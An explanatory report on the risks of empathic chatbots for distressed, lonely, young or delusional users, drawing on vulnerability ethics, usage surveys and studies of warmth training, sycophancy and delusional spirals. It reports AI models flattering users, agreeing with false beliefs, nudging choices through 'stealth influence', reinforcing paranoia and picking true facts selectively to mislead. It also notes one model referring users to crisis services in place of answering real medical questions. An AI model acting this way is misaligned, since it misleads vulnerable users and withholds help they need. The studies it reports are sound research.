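# Risks of synthetic empathy for vulnerable users of mental health, support and tutoring AI

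## Synthetic empathy and vulnerable users

Synthetic empathy is language or voice that makes an AI system appear to recognise and share a user's feelings, whether or not the system feels anything. It appears in therapy chatbots, which deliver psychological treatment or exercises; companion chatbots, which act as a friend, partner or character; and some AI tutors. Many people also get it from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which their makers did not build for therapy. Empathic design means the choices in training, prompting and product features that make a system seem caring, such as giving a chatbot a memory for personal details or training it to open with a kind word.

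Worries about synthetic empathy mostly concern users who are distressed, lonely, delusional or young. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that the same warm reply may console one user, draw another into dependence and strengthen someone else's delusion. If they are right, nobody can judge a reply from its wording alone.

### One message, three replies

Suppose a student types at one in the morning: "I failed the chemistry test and nobody cares about me."

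A therapy chatbot might reply that this sounds painful and ask whether the student is safe tonight. It might also suggest writing the thought down with the evidence for and against it, a common exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy. A companion chatbot might reply, "I care about you. I was hoping you'd write. I'm always here to listen," and then ask about the roommate the student complained about last week. A tutor might offer a line of sympathy and return to question four, or it might treat the whole message as being about chemistry.

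Any of these could suit the student or fail them, because the message doesn't show whether the student is tired and cross, has been depressed for months, or is thinking about suicide.

Replies that sound caring tend to name the feeling ("that sounds lonely") and validate it, which means treating it as understandable. Many also express first-person concern, such as "I care about you", and memory lets the exchanges build up a shared history. Xu and colleagues hold that none of these features is deceptive alone, but that together they encourage the user to read the exchange as a relationship. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from a research spring school in Paris, adds constant availability and a habit of affirming the user and rarely challenging them. Part of the appeal is therefore separate from the wording, since no friend of the student will answer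 at one every night.

A relational style of wording uses first-person, affectionate language that suggests a bond, as in the companion's reply above. In a transparent style, the system is also supportive but states that it is not human and has no feelings.

Sounding empathic, feeling empathy and looking after someone well are three different things. Fernandes, in *Empathy-Simulating Chatbots*, separates emotional empathy (resonating with another person's feeling), cognitive empathy (understanding it) and motivational empathy (wanting the person's situation to improve). She accepts that chatbots can imitate cognitive empathy by picking up emotional cues and responding supportively, but argues that this falls short of true empathy. Muthukumar (2025), in *Empathy AI in healthcare*, describes clinical empathy as understanding the patient's perspective, communicating that understanding and acting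 on it.

Muthukumar also ran a small experiment showing that wording alone can make a reply seem compassionate. Thirty people rated replies to nine imagined scenarios, such as delivering difficult news, on a scale from 1 (not at all compassionate) to 5. UK healthcare professionals wrote one reply to each scenario, and ChatGPT and Claude produced the others. Both chatbots averaged 4.1 and the professionals 2.6. The chatbot replies date from January 2024, so the models are now very old. Longer replies tended to score higher whoever wrote them, and the professionals were filling in an online form, with no patient in front of them. The raters judged only how compassionate the text seemed. Competent care for the student would include asking about suicide, knowing what to do with the answer, and checking again the next day, and a reply can score well on compassion without any of that.

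People have read feeling into software since at least the 1960s, when users of Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA credited it with an understanding that its simple mechanism did not justify. This tendency is now called the ELIZA effect. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish the human-like cues that designers put into a system from the human-like qualities that users attribute to it. They also suggest that people may respond to a machine as if it had a mind even when they know it is a machine.

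### What philosophers mean by vulnerability

In everyday speech "vulnerable" often names a type of person. Philosophers who work on medical ethics use the word more widely. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, start from the point that everyone is vulnerable, since everyone has a body that can suffer harm and everyone depends on other people. Some people are then more than ordinarily vulnerable, and the three philosophers sort the reasons into overlapping kinds:

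- Inherent vulnerability comes with being human. Its extent varies with age, health, disability and the support a person has.
- Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, or gets worse because of them. It can be brief, as for an insured family in a rich country whose house has flooded, or it can last for years.
- Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive or unjust relationships, and also from help that backfires. It undermines a person's agency or deepens their sense of powerlessness.

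The philosophers' main example of help that backfires is the Australian government's 2007 intervention in the Northern Territory, which followed a report on the sexual abuse of Aboriginal children. The government presented the intervention as protection, but the philosophers judge that it made the communities it was supposed to protect vulnerable in new ways.

Xu and colleagues apply the pathogenic category to chatbots. A system built to comfort people may deepen their dependency, and one built to reduce loneliness may displace the relationships that would have relieved it. This charge is more specific than saying that chatbots make mistakes, because it attributes the harm to the help itself. It is also harder to prove, because it requires evidence that the user ended up worse off than they would have been without the chatbot, and an account of a heavy user who fared badly is not enough by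 itself.

The bioethicist Florencia Luna describes vulnerability as layers that add up and can come or go separately. In one of her examples, repeated in *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration*, a woman becomes vulnerable by living in a country that restricts reproductive rights, not simply by being a woman, and she is more vulnerable if she is also poor and illiterate. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* applies the idea to psychiatry and uses "trigger" for the conditions that turn a standing risk into actual harm. The student's layers might include being sixteen, sleeping badly and having just changed schools, with the failed test as the trigger. A month later, with a friend or two and some sleep, the same student might send the same message and be in much less danger.

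Xu and colleagues build on this with the term "vulnerability situation", which means a combination of user state, topic, relationship and product features that makes an empathic response more likely to cause harm. There is a separate dispute over whether safeguards should be based on such situations or on fixed groups such as minors.

### What vulnerability adds to the ethical concerns

Fernandes objects to empathy-simulating chatbots mainly because she thinks they deceive users in two ways. Some users may not realise that they are talking to a machine. Others know that they are but still believe that the machine understands them and resonates with their feelings, so they may come to rely on it too heavily.

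A clear label deals with the first problem but does much less for the other. Chavan and colleagues say that transparency is necessary but not sufficient, since fully aware users still form deep attachments. Arguably, a person who knows the facts is not deceived, any more than a reader who cries over a novel, and that seems right for some users and some sentences. "That sounds lonely" is a remark about the student and can be accurate whatever produced it, but "I was worried about you" is a claim about the system that the user cannot check. Whether or not machines could ever feel, the deception argument requires only that the impression of feeling go well beyond the evidence, and a distressed person is badly placed to notice the gap. Fernandes herself allows some deception in health care if it brings real benefits, such as help for people who would otherwise get none.

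Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone. The philosopher Robert Goodin, whose work Rogers and colleagues discuss, thought the danger was greatest when one party controls something that the other needs and cannot get elsewhere. Sympathy in the middle of the night can be such a good. A company that earns more when users stay longer has a reason to offer sympathy in whatever form keeps them talking. This incentive explains why lonely users are a greater concern than contented ones, although it does not prove that any given company acts on it.

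Goodin also concluded from this that the more one person's interests depend on another's choices, the greater the other's duty to protect them. He thought it didn't matter how the dependence arose. Rogers and colleagues, following the philosopher Eva Kittay, disagree. Their disagreement is important for chatbots because, if the origin of the dependence matters, a company whose product encouraged an attachment owes the user more than a company whose product the user came to rely on without encouragement.

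Warmth can make it unclear whether a decision is the user's own. Xu and colleagues describe "stealth influence", in which a system presents one option as the caring one and the user comes to feel that the choice was their own. If a companion chatbot gently suggests, several nights in a row, that a student's roommate isn't worth the trouble, the student may give up on the roommate without noticing any pressure. The student's agreement is weak evidence of autonomy because the chatbot's influence produced it.

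The company also has more power than the user. It knows how the system works, keeps the record of what the user confided and can change the product whenever it likes. Users of Replika, a companion app, had no say when its maker altered or removed features including erotic role-play. Chavan and colleagues write that users reported grief and a sense of betrayal after the change.

Xu and colleagues argue that a colder system is unsafe in a different way, because refusing to acknowledge distress can hurt people whose distress comes partly from not being believed. They also predict that users who meet refusals on well-run platforms will move to less supervised ones, though this could be wrong for many users.

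Miller's *Vulnerability*, a review of a later book edited by Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds, draws a distinction that helps explain why the case for warmth is persuasive. Vulnerability involves the possibility of harm, Miller writes, whereas dependency involves the certainty of need. A warm reply might harm the student, but the student certainly needs something now, and a system that only refuses politely avoids that risk without meeting the need. Whether a software company has a duty to meet it is debatable, though a company that has advertised its product as a sympathetic listener is in a poor position to deny that duty.

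### Care, company and schoolwork

The weight each concern deserves depends on the setting. In mental health care, the purpose is treatment. When a clinic offers a chatbot to its patients, the clinic is responsible for the treatment, and ideally a clinician can see when a patient gets worse. A person who downloads a therapy app on their own may have only the app's company to rely on. The word "therapy" still leads them to expect competence, so a kind reply that misses a suicide risk is a failure of care even if the user liked it.

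Informal emotional support has a looser purpose, which may be comfort, companionship or just someone to complain to. No professional is in charge, and often no other person knows about the conversation. The user may have opened a general-purpose chatbot to fix a spreadsheet and drifted into talking about a divorce. The company that runs the chatbot makes nearly all the decisions about safety, and the conversation has no natural end point at which anyone would check how the user is doing.

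A tutor's purpose is to help the student learn, which sometimes requires telling the student that an answer is wrong. Comforting the student can help or hinder that learning. Schools have duties to their pupils that a companion app's maker does not, and a teacher may be in the room during the day, but not late at night. *Supporting the development of critical data literacies in higher education* describes how most writing on vulnerable students bases an institution's duties on its agreement with them. Goodin would reject that basis, because he counted teachers and students, like doctors and patients, among the relationships in which duty follows from dependence. On his view, a tutoring company could owe the student something even if its only contract is with the school.

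Chavan and colleagues recommend human oversight in mental health, caregiving and education. Oversight is easiest to arrange where an institution already employs people to provide it, and hardest for informal support, where there may be no institution.

### How many people seek emotional support from AI

The best recent figure for adults comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 Americans in February 2026, which found that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). That is roughly a fifth of chatbot users, since only about half of US adults use chatbots at all. The share falls sharply with age, from 20% at ages 18 to 29 to 13% at 30 to 49, 4% at 50 to 64 and 2% at 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

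Estimates for teenagers vary much more. Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026) reports Pew's figure of 12%, compared with 54% who use AI for schoolwork. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the share at 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21, up from 13.1% a year earlier. The criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI* reports that 60.2% of them had used a conversational chatbot and that 49.2% of those users, or about 30% of all the teenagers surveyed, had sought emotional or mental health support.

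The estimates vary partly because the researchers counted different things. RAND asked about advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which includes many ordinary bad days, and its sample included young adults. Hinduja and Patchin counted anyone who had used a chatbot even once or twice. Sandle (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, reports a far lower figure for England, where nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed had turned to chatbots for mental health support. Use was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people, mostly in addition to other help. It would be unwise to quote any one of these figures as the share of teenagers who confide in AI.

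Companionship is a separate question from support. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup study of more than 16,000 young people worldwide, in which 33% said they had an AI companion. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most who had an AI companion also had a close human friend. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports a Common Sense Media survey in which nearly half of US children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or AI companion. Most children said they used chatbots both for homework and when stressed, lonely or anxious, so the student's message about chemistry and loneliness is fairly ordinary.

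Young people may use chatbots for mental health advice without the people around them knowing. Becker's Behavioral Health's *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI* reports that 63.3% of the young people in the RAND survey who used chatbots for this purpose had told nobody about it.

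## Why warm models make more errors when users are sad

When users don't tell anyone what a chatbot advised, nobody else can catch its mistakes, so it matters whether a caring tone makes mistakes more common. The best evidence that it can is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), a *Nature* paper from the Oxford Internet Institute. The researchers trained warmer copies of five language models and put the same questions to each original and its copy. The warmer copies got more answers wrong, and on average the gap was widest when the message expressed sadness.

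### Making five models warmer

The researchers sampled 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 chatbot replies, from a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had donated. The sample had equal shares of factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice, refusals and everything else, so that the models wouldn't learn to be warm about only one kind of task. The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite every reply as if the user's closest friend were speaking. They instructed it to add empathy, reassurance and validation without changing the facts, and they checked a sample of 50 rewrites.

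The researchers then fine-tuned five models: Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. Fine-tuning means continuing a finished model's training on a small set of examples so that it picks up their manner. To check that the training had made the models warmer, the researchers used a score that compares how likely a passage is to follow "My friend said" and "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer. The score rose steeply during the first two passes through the examples and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the versions from the second pass.

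The test questions all had checkable answers and covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam problems reworded to sound like a person asking about a brother or a wife. Each question appeared both on its own and with an added remark about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the chatbot or how much was at stake. A sad version might open with "I'm feeling down about everything lately." In half of the versions, the user also stated a wrong belief about the answer. GPT-4o graded about 440,000 replies.

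Some of the warm replies were badly wrong. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* describes a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model answered that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker, but the warm copy replied that declassified American documents supported the escape. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) includes an example that is more worrying for a frightened user. Most models dismiss the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack, but a warm one called it "fascinating" that coughing can sometimes bring relief.

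### How many extra errors

The warm models' error rate on plain questions was 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was largest on medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest on trivia (4.9). The overall gap widened to 8.87 points when users expressed sadness, anger or happiness, and to 11.9 for sadness alone. Anger and happiness made no reliable difference by themselves. The gap narrowed to 5.24 points when users expressed admiration for the chatbot.

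If 1,000 people each asked a plain question, a warm model would give about 74 more wrong answers than the original model. If they all also wrote that they were feeling sad, the difference would be about 119.

False beliefs also widened the gap. When the user stated one, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The difference was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion, and 6.8 points when the message contained neither. The 6.8 and 7.43 figures both describe plain questions, but 6.8 matches a simple average over the five models, while 7.43 comes from a regression that adjusts for the model and the test. A student who writes "I'm useless at this, covalent bonds are when one atom gives the other an electron, right?" combines a false belief with an emotion, and warm models did worst on such messages.

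The averages combine models with very different results. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the results for each model separately. This table shows the extra errors of the warm copies in percentage points, with simple averages in the last row.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
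|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

On average, sadness widened the accuracy gap between warm models and their originals. The gap grew in three models but narrowed in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, one of which was the most accurate of the five. Where the gap grew, almost all of the change came from the warm models making more errors, since the originals answered sad users about as accurately as anyone else. Warm Qwen-32B got slightly more than half of its answers wrong when the user was both sad and mistaken.

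Several of the averages in the table are below ten points and none is near 30, although the paper's abstract gives the extra errors as 10 to 30 points. That range fits the worse combinations of model and message, of which the highest in the table is 27.5 for Qwen-32B. In their press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", where 30% is the upper limit. Seven points on plain questions and twelve when users express sadness are better figures to remember.

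### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the models on multiple-choice questions covering broad knowledge and on school maths problems. The warm copies did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the larger models' extra errors, but it could explain those of the smallest. The warm copies also refused harmful requests about as often as before, which suggests that the training hadn't weakened their safeguards.

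Adjusting for reply length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.43 points to 6.99. Length could have mattered because the grader accepted a reply if any part of it was correct, and a shorter reply has less room to include the right answer. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, while the original models' replies averaged 877.

The most informative control was "cold" fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. According to the earlier version of the paper, the researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual errors GPT-4o introduced when writing the warm replies should therefore mostly have reached the cold models too, so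 it's unlikely that the warm models were just repeating GPT-4o's mistakes.

Finally, the researchers used a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model receives before the conversation starts, to ask three models to be warm. The effects were smaller and less consistent. Llama-70B became 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions but 3.7 points less accurate when the user was sad and mistaken, while Qwen-32B became less accurate in both cases, by 4.1 and 10.3 points respectively. Some of the trade-off can therefore appear without retraining.

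### A challenge from neutral fine-tuning

The cold replies were blunt and brief as well as unemotional, which may help accuracy. Llama-70B improved after cold training. A fairer comparison would use models trained on the original, unrewritten replies.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) compared warm and neutral training on three small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The neutral copies got worse by about as much as the warm ones, and sometimes by more. On the misconceptions test, Llama-8B fell from 74% to 65% whether it was trained on neutral or warm replies. On maths, a DeepSeek model fell from 82% to 55% after neutral training and to 59% after warm training. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to distribution shift, meaning that the long, casual chats used in training differ from the short factual questions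 used in the tests.

This is a serious objection to attributing all 7.43 points to warmth, but a weaker one to the *Nature* paper's result about sadness. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, the size at which the Oxford researchers had also seen general damage. They also never tested their neutral copies on the messages from sad users. In the Oxford data, when the user was sad, cold Qwen-32B was less than one point worse than the original, while warm Qwen-32B was nearly 21 points worse. If training on chats alone explained the errors, the cold copy should have become much worse too.

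In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, and most of the lost accuracy came back even when all the replies were warm. But the three warm models still scored 23, 9 and 13 points lower than their originals on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. Copies whose tone varied with the task did better on this test in every case. Warmth training may therefore reduce general knowledge less than the *Nature* figures imply, and do more of its damage in conversations where the user wants a particular answer.

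### Why warmth might bring agreement with it

Ibrahim and colleagues note that people protect relationships by softening hard truths, telling white lies and avoiding contradiction, especially when the other person is struggling. A language model learns from human writing, in which comforting words and a reluctance to correct someone may often occur together. Training the model to produce more comforting words could then also make it correct people less often. This would explain why users' sadness increased errors the most, since a friend's sadness is a common reason for letting a mistake pass.

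They also suggest that human ratings play a part. Companies train models partly on which replies people prefer, and raters may prefer a kind wrong answer to a blunt correct one. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers some indirect support, as people tended to rate chatbots that agreed uncritically as more empathic, with a moderate correlation of .34. But this finding is about how people perceive chatbots, so it can't show how any model learned to agree uncritically.

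In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for a mechanism inside a model. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. Artificially strengthening or weakening these patterns changed how often the model was sycophantic. The Transmitter reports that the patterns for "happy", "loving" and "calm" led Claude to agree with inaccurate statements. Suppressing such patterns made the model less sycophantic but harsher.

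The "loving" pattern also becomes active when a user writes that everything is terrible, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). When researchers strengthen this pattern, the model agrees with false claims more often, which doesn't require it to feel anything. Anthropic traces the patterns to the model's early training on human text, which fits the Oxford explanation well. But the researchers strengthened the patterns artificially, and in an ordinary conversation with a sad user, the patterns may be too weak to cause errors.

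### How far the result reaches

The models in the *Nature* study are old. Its version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, and today's leading models are far more capable. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five models and had one of the smaller gaps. This might mean that more capable models have smaller gaps, but five models are too few to establish that.

The fine-tuning that Ibrahim and colleagues used is only one way to make a model warm. Large companies use more elaborate training, which might protect accuracy better. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that many makers of companion and counselling apps will keep using cheap fine-tuning much like theirs. That is plausible, and those apps attract the users for whom errors are most worrying.

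Automated grading is a smaller problem. Two of the researchers graded 235 answers by hand. GPT-4o, the automated grader, agreed with one of them 90% of the time and with the other 86%, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 96%. Grading mistakes could create the gap only if they consistently favoured the original models. GPT-4o also wrote the warm training examples and was one of the models tested, which is a slight concern.

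A larger limitation is that the experiment involved no patients or pupils. The researchers simulated sad users by attaching five stock remarks to quiz questions. Nobody in distress read the replies, so the study measured wrong answers but not how many people would believe them or come to harm. The researchers concede that messages combining a personal disclosure with a factual question may be fairly rare in practice. But they trained the models on everyday chats, and more intimate training data might make the problem worse.

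Emotional wording has had mixed effects on models that have not been made warmer. In *TEMPER* (2026), rewriting maths and reasoning problems in emotional language lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points across eighteen models. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), putting an emotional passage before a question rarely changed accuracy much. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) reports changes of less than 2% on a sycophancy test. The results may differ because *TEMPER* reworded the problems themselves, while the other two studies only added to them. The Oxford researchers also only added remarks, which barely affected their original models.

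Medical questions may be an exception. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions and found that medical reasoning got worse in five of the six models they tested. An ordinary Llama-8B's score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis services instead of answering, which would leave a distressed person's real medical question unanswered. The same remarks made all six models somewhat more honest under pressure, so emotional wording doesn't always push a model towards agreement.

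### Keeping warmth and accuracy together

Newer models still show a version of the trade-off. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-6-Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In ten-turn conversations, another AI system played a user who pressed for unjustified agreement or disclosed something painful. An automated judge scored sycophancy separately from failures to properly acknowledge the user's feelings and choices. Nobody retrained the models to be warmer, so this isn't a replication of the *Nature* study.

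With a standard system prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to make them so, nearly always after their first reply. A prompt that put accuracy first sharply reduced sycophancy but made most of the models colder. GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, while its failures to respond properly to feelings rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while failures to respond properly to feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

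Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt asking for firmness about facts and proportionate warmth, and tested it on four of the models. Sycophancy fell to 8.2% in GPT-6-Astra and 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each of the four mishandled the user's feelings in at most 2 of the 110 conversations that tested for this. The researchers had tuned the prompt against their own scoring rules, so it would probably do worse on someone else's test. Even so, the results leave companies little excuse for making a chatbot cold just to make it less agreeable.

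Training might achieve more than a prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. Anthropic has tried something related. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an analysis of roughly 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Users also pushed back most often in relationship conversations, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they did.

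Anthropic invented relationship scenarios based on the common kinds of pushback. During training, Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Anthropic then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Much else had changed between the two models, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new scenarios contributed. It also gives no measure of warmth, so the newer model could also be less sympathetic.

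Researchers did check warmth for two methods. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one, which trains models with a persona less inclined to go along with others. These models were safer than those given ordinary warmth training and still warmer than the originals, but their general knowledge declined modestly.

Shi and colleagues instead varied the tone of the training replies by subject, making them direct for maths, firm for mistaken claims, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Llama-8B then resisted a user's stated view more often, but the rate rose only from 4% to 10%. Uniform warmth training still produced the most empathetic replies in 17 of 18 comparisons. Shi and colleagues also chose the tone for each example based on its dataset, so the model got little training on messages like the student's, which combine chemistry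 and loneliness.

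## How long, agreeable conversations can reinforce delusions

One over-agreeable reply does limited harm if the user then discusses the question with somebody else. Since 2025, journalists and psychiatrists have described people who talked to a chatbot for weeks and came to believe that it was conscious, that they had made a great discovery or that the world depended on them. The press often calls this "AI psychosis".

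That name blurs the distinction between delusions and psychosis. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, use the standard psychiatric definition of a delusion, a fixed belief that doesn't change when the evidence goes against it. Psychosis is a wider syndrome, which *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes as a clinically significant distortion of reality that mainly involves delusions or hallucinations. A person can therefore have a delusion without the other symptoms of psychosis.

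### The feedback loop

*Folie à deux*, French for "madness of two", is an old psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person and a chatbot can fall into something similar.

Suppose a woman writes that her colleagues went quiet when she walked in, and asks whether they might be plotting against her. The chatbot replies that her suspicion makes sense. She becomes more confident, because a knowledgeable and sympathetic listener seems to have reached the same view independently. In her next message, she says they are plotting and asks what they want. The chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so its next answer is likely to assume the plot is real, which makes her even more confident.

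Other people can interrupt this process by disagreeing. Psychiatrists use "reality-testing" to mean checking one's beliefs against the outside world, and people do much of it by talking to each other. An isolated user has fewer of these conversations and more time for the chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues add that socially anxious people may come to prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, which leaves them even fewer chances to hear a second opinion.

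Mental illness may also strengthen the feedback loop. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, a bias psychologists call "jumping to conclusions", so one confirming reply could shift their beliefs more than it would shift someone else's.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea by having two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other in 300 simulated conversations. One copy played a user with some degree of paranoia. The other played a chatbot with one of six personalities, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. They discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns, and paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. The result shows that this chatbot's replies drift towards the user's state of mind, but it can't show how human users' beliefs would change because none took part.

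It's also unclear how much a caring manner adds to plain agreement. Dohnány and colleagues think an emotional bond makes users less sceptical, and two of them have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at British clinics. But they cite an experiment on general knowledge in which believing the chatbot was intelligent predicted larger shifts in people's beliefs, and believing it was conscious was a weaker predictor. A cold but authoritative chatbot might therefore drive the loop too. In the 2025 preprint of their paper, Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of the proposal speculative and say that nobody knows how common the loop is.

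### A perfectly rational user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this loop in which even a user who handles evidence flawlessly can become almost certain of something false.

In their example, the user is considering two hypotheses: vaccines are dangerous (H = 0) or vaccines are safe (H = 1). The second is true, but she starts out thinking each equally likely. Every round of conversation then has four steps:

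1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
2. The bot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, such as news headlines. Each has a 2/5 chance of pointing to danger if vaccines are safe, and a 3/5 chance if they are dangerous.
3. With probability π, the bot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise, it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
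4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the mistaken assumption that the bot is always impartial.

The parameter π measures how often the bot flatters, from never (π = 0) to always (π = 1). Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models.

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow with odds. The user multiplies her old odds by how much more likely the report would be if vaccines were dangerous than if they were safe:

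new odds of danger = old odds × P(report if dangerous) / P(report if safe)

The ratio for a report of danger is 3/5 divided by 2/5, or 1.5, so each such report multiplies her odds by 1.5. Her odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 1.5 to 1 (60% confidence in danger) after one report, 2.25 to 1 (69%) after two, and 3.375 to 1 (77%) after three. Each report of safety divides the odds by 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more reports of danger than of safety, she is over 99% sure, the level Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

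An honest bot usually corrects her false belief, because 60% of its reports point to safety. Flattery weakens this correction as she becomes more confident in the false belief. When π is 0.5, the chance that the next report points to danger is half her current confidence in that belief plus 20 percentage points. This chance is 45% when she is undecided, so the next report is still slightly more likely to point to safety. It rises to exactly 50% after one report of danger and to 55% after two, when the conversation tends to move her further from the truth.

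Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π. With an honest bot, catastrophic spirals were very rare (below 1%, by the model's arithmetic). The rate rose with π, reaching 50% when the bot always flattered. Even at π = 0.1, it was significantly higher than with an honest bot. Many of the other simulated users quickly became certain of the truth, since flattery also reinforces correct opinions.

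The researchers also simulated a bot that made up evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion. It caused some spirals, but significantly fewer than the flattering bot at every value of π above zero. False information alone therefore didn't explain the result.

### Truthful flattery and forewarned users

Chandra and colleagues then prevented the bot from inventing anything. Spirals became less common, but their frequency still increased with π and was again significantly higher than with an honest bot at π = 0.1. The bot could still choose which truth to report. When vaccines are safe, a randomly picked headline points to danger 40% of the time, but a bot choosing between two headlines has at least one that does so 64% of the time. A chatbot that cites only real sources can therefore still mislead a worried user by choosing which ones to cite.

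Next, the researchers told the user exactly how the bot flatters, but not how often. She now had to estimate the rate of flattery, π, together with the safety of vaccines. Spirals became much rarer at every value of π, but they remained significantly more common than with an honest bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. They became less common once π reached 0.6, because she could recognise constant flattery and discount what the bot told her. Occasional flattery was more dangerous because the bot's replies also contained real information, which gave her a reason to keep listening.

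Combining warnings with a restriction to true statements didn't eliminate the risk either. Spirals were still significantly more common than with an honest bot when π was 0.2 or higher. Among forewarned users, a sycophantic bot that told only the truth caused more spirals than one that lied, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. Warnings and factual accuracy are both worth having, but a company that wants to prevent spirals also has to reduce sycophancy.

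### What the model leaves out

The simulated user starts out undecided, which overstates how plausible the beliefs in the press reports would seem at first. Someone who gave an idea a one-in-a-million chance would need 46 more confirming replies than contrary ones to become 99% sure of it, and would hardly ever bring it up. The simulation is therefore better at explaining how a suspicion becomes a firm belief than where a bizarre idea comes from.

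She also has no friends, moods, need for sleep or attachment to the bot. All her evidence comes from the conversation, and she counts every reply as new evidence, whereas a real chatbot may repeat the same point in different words.

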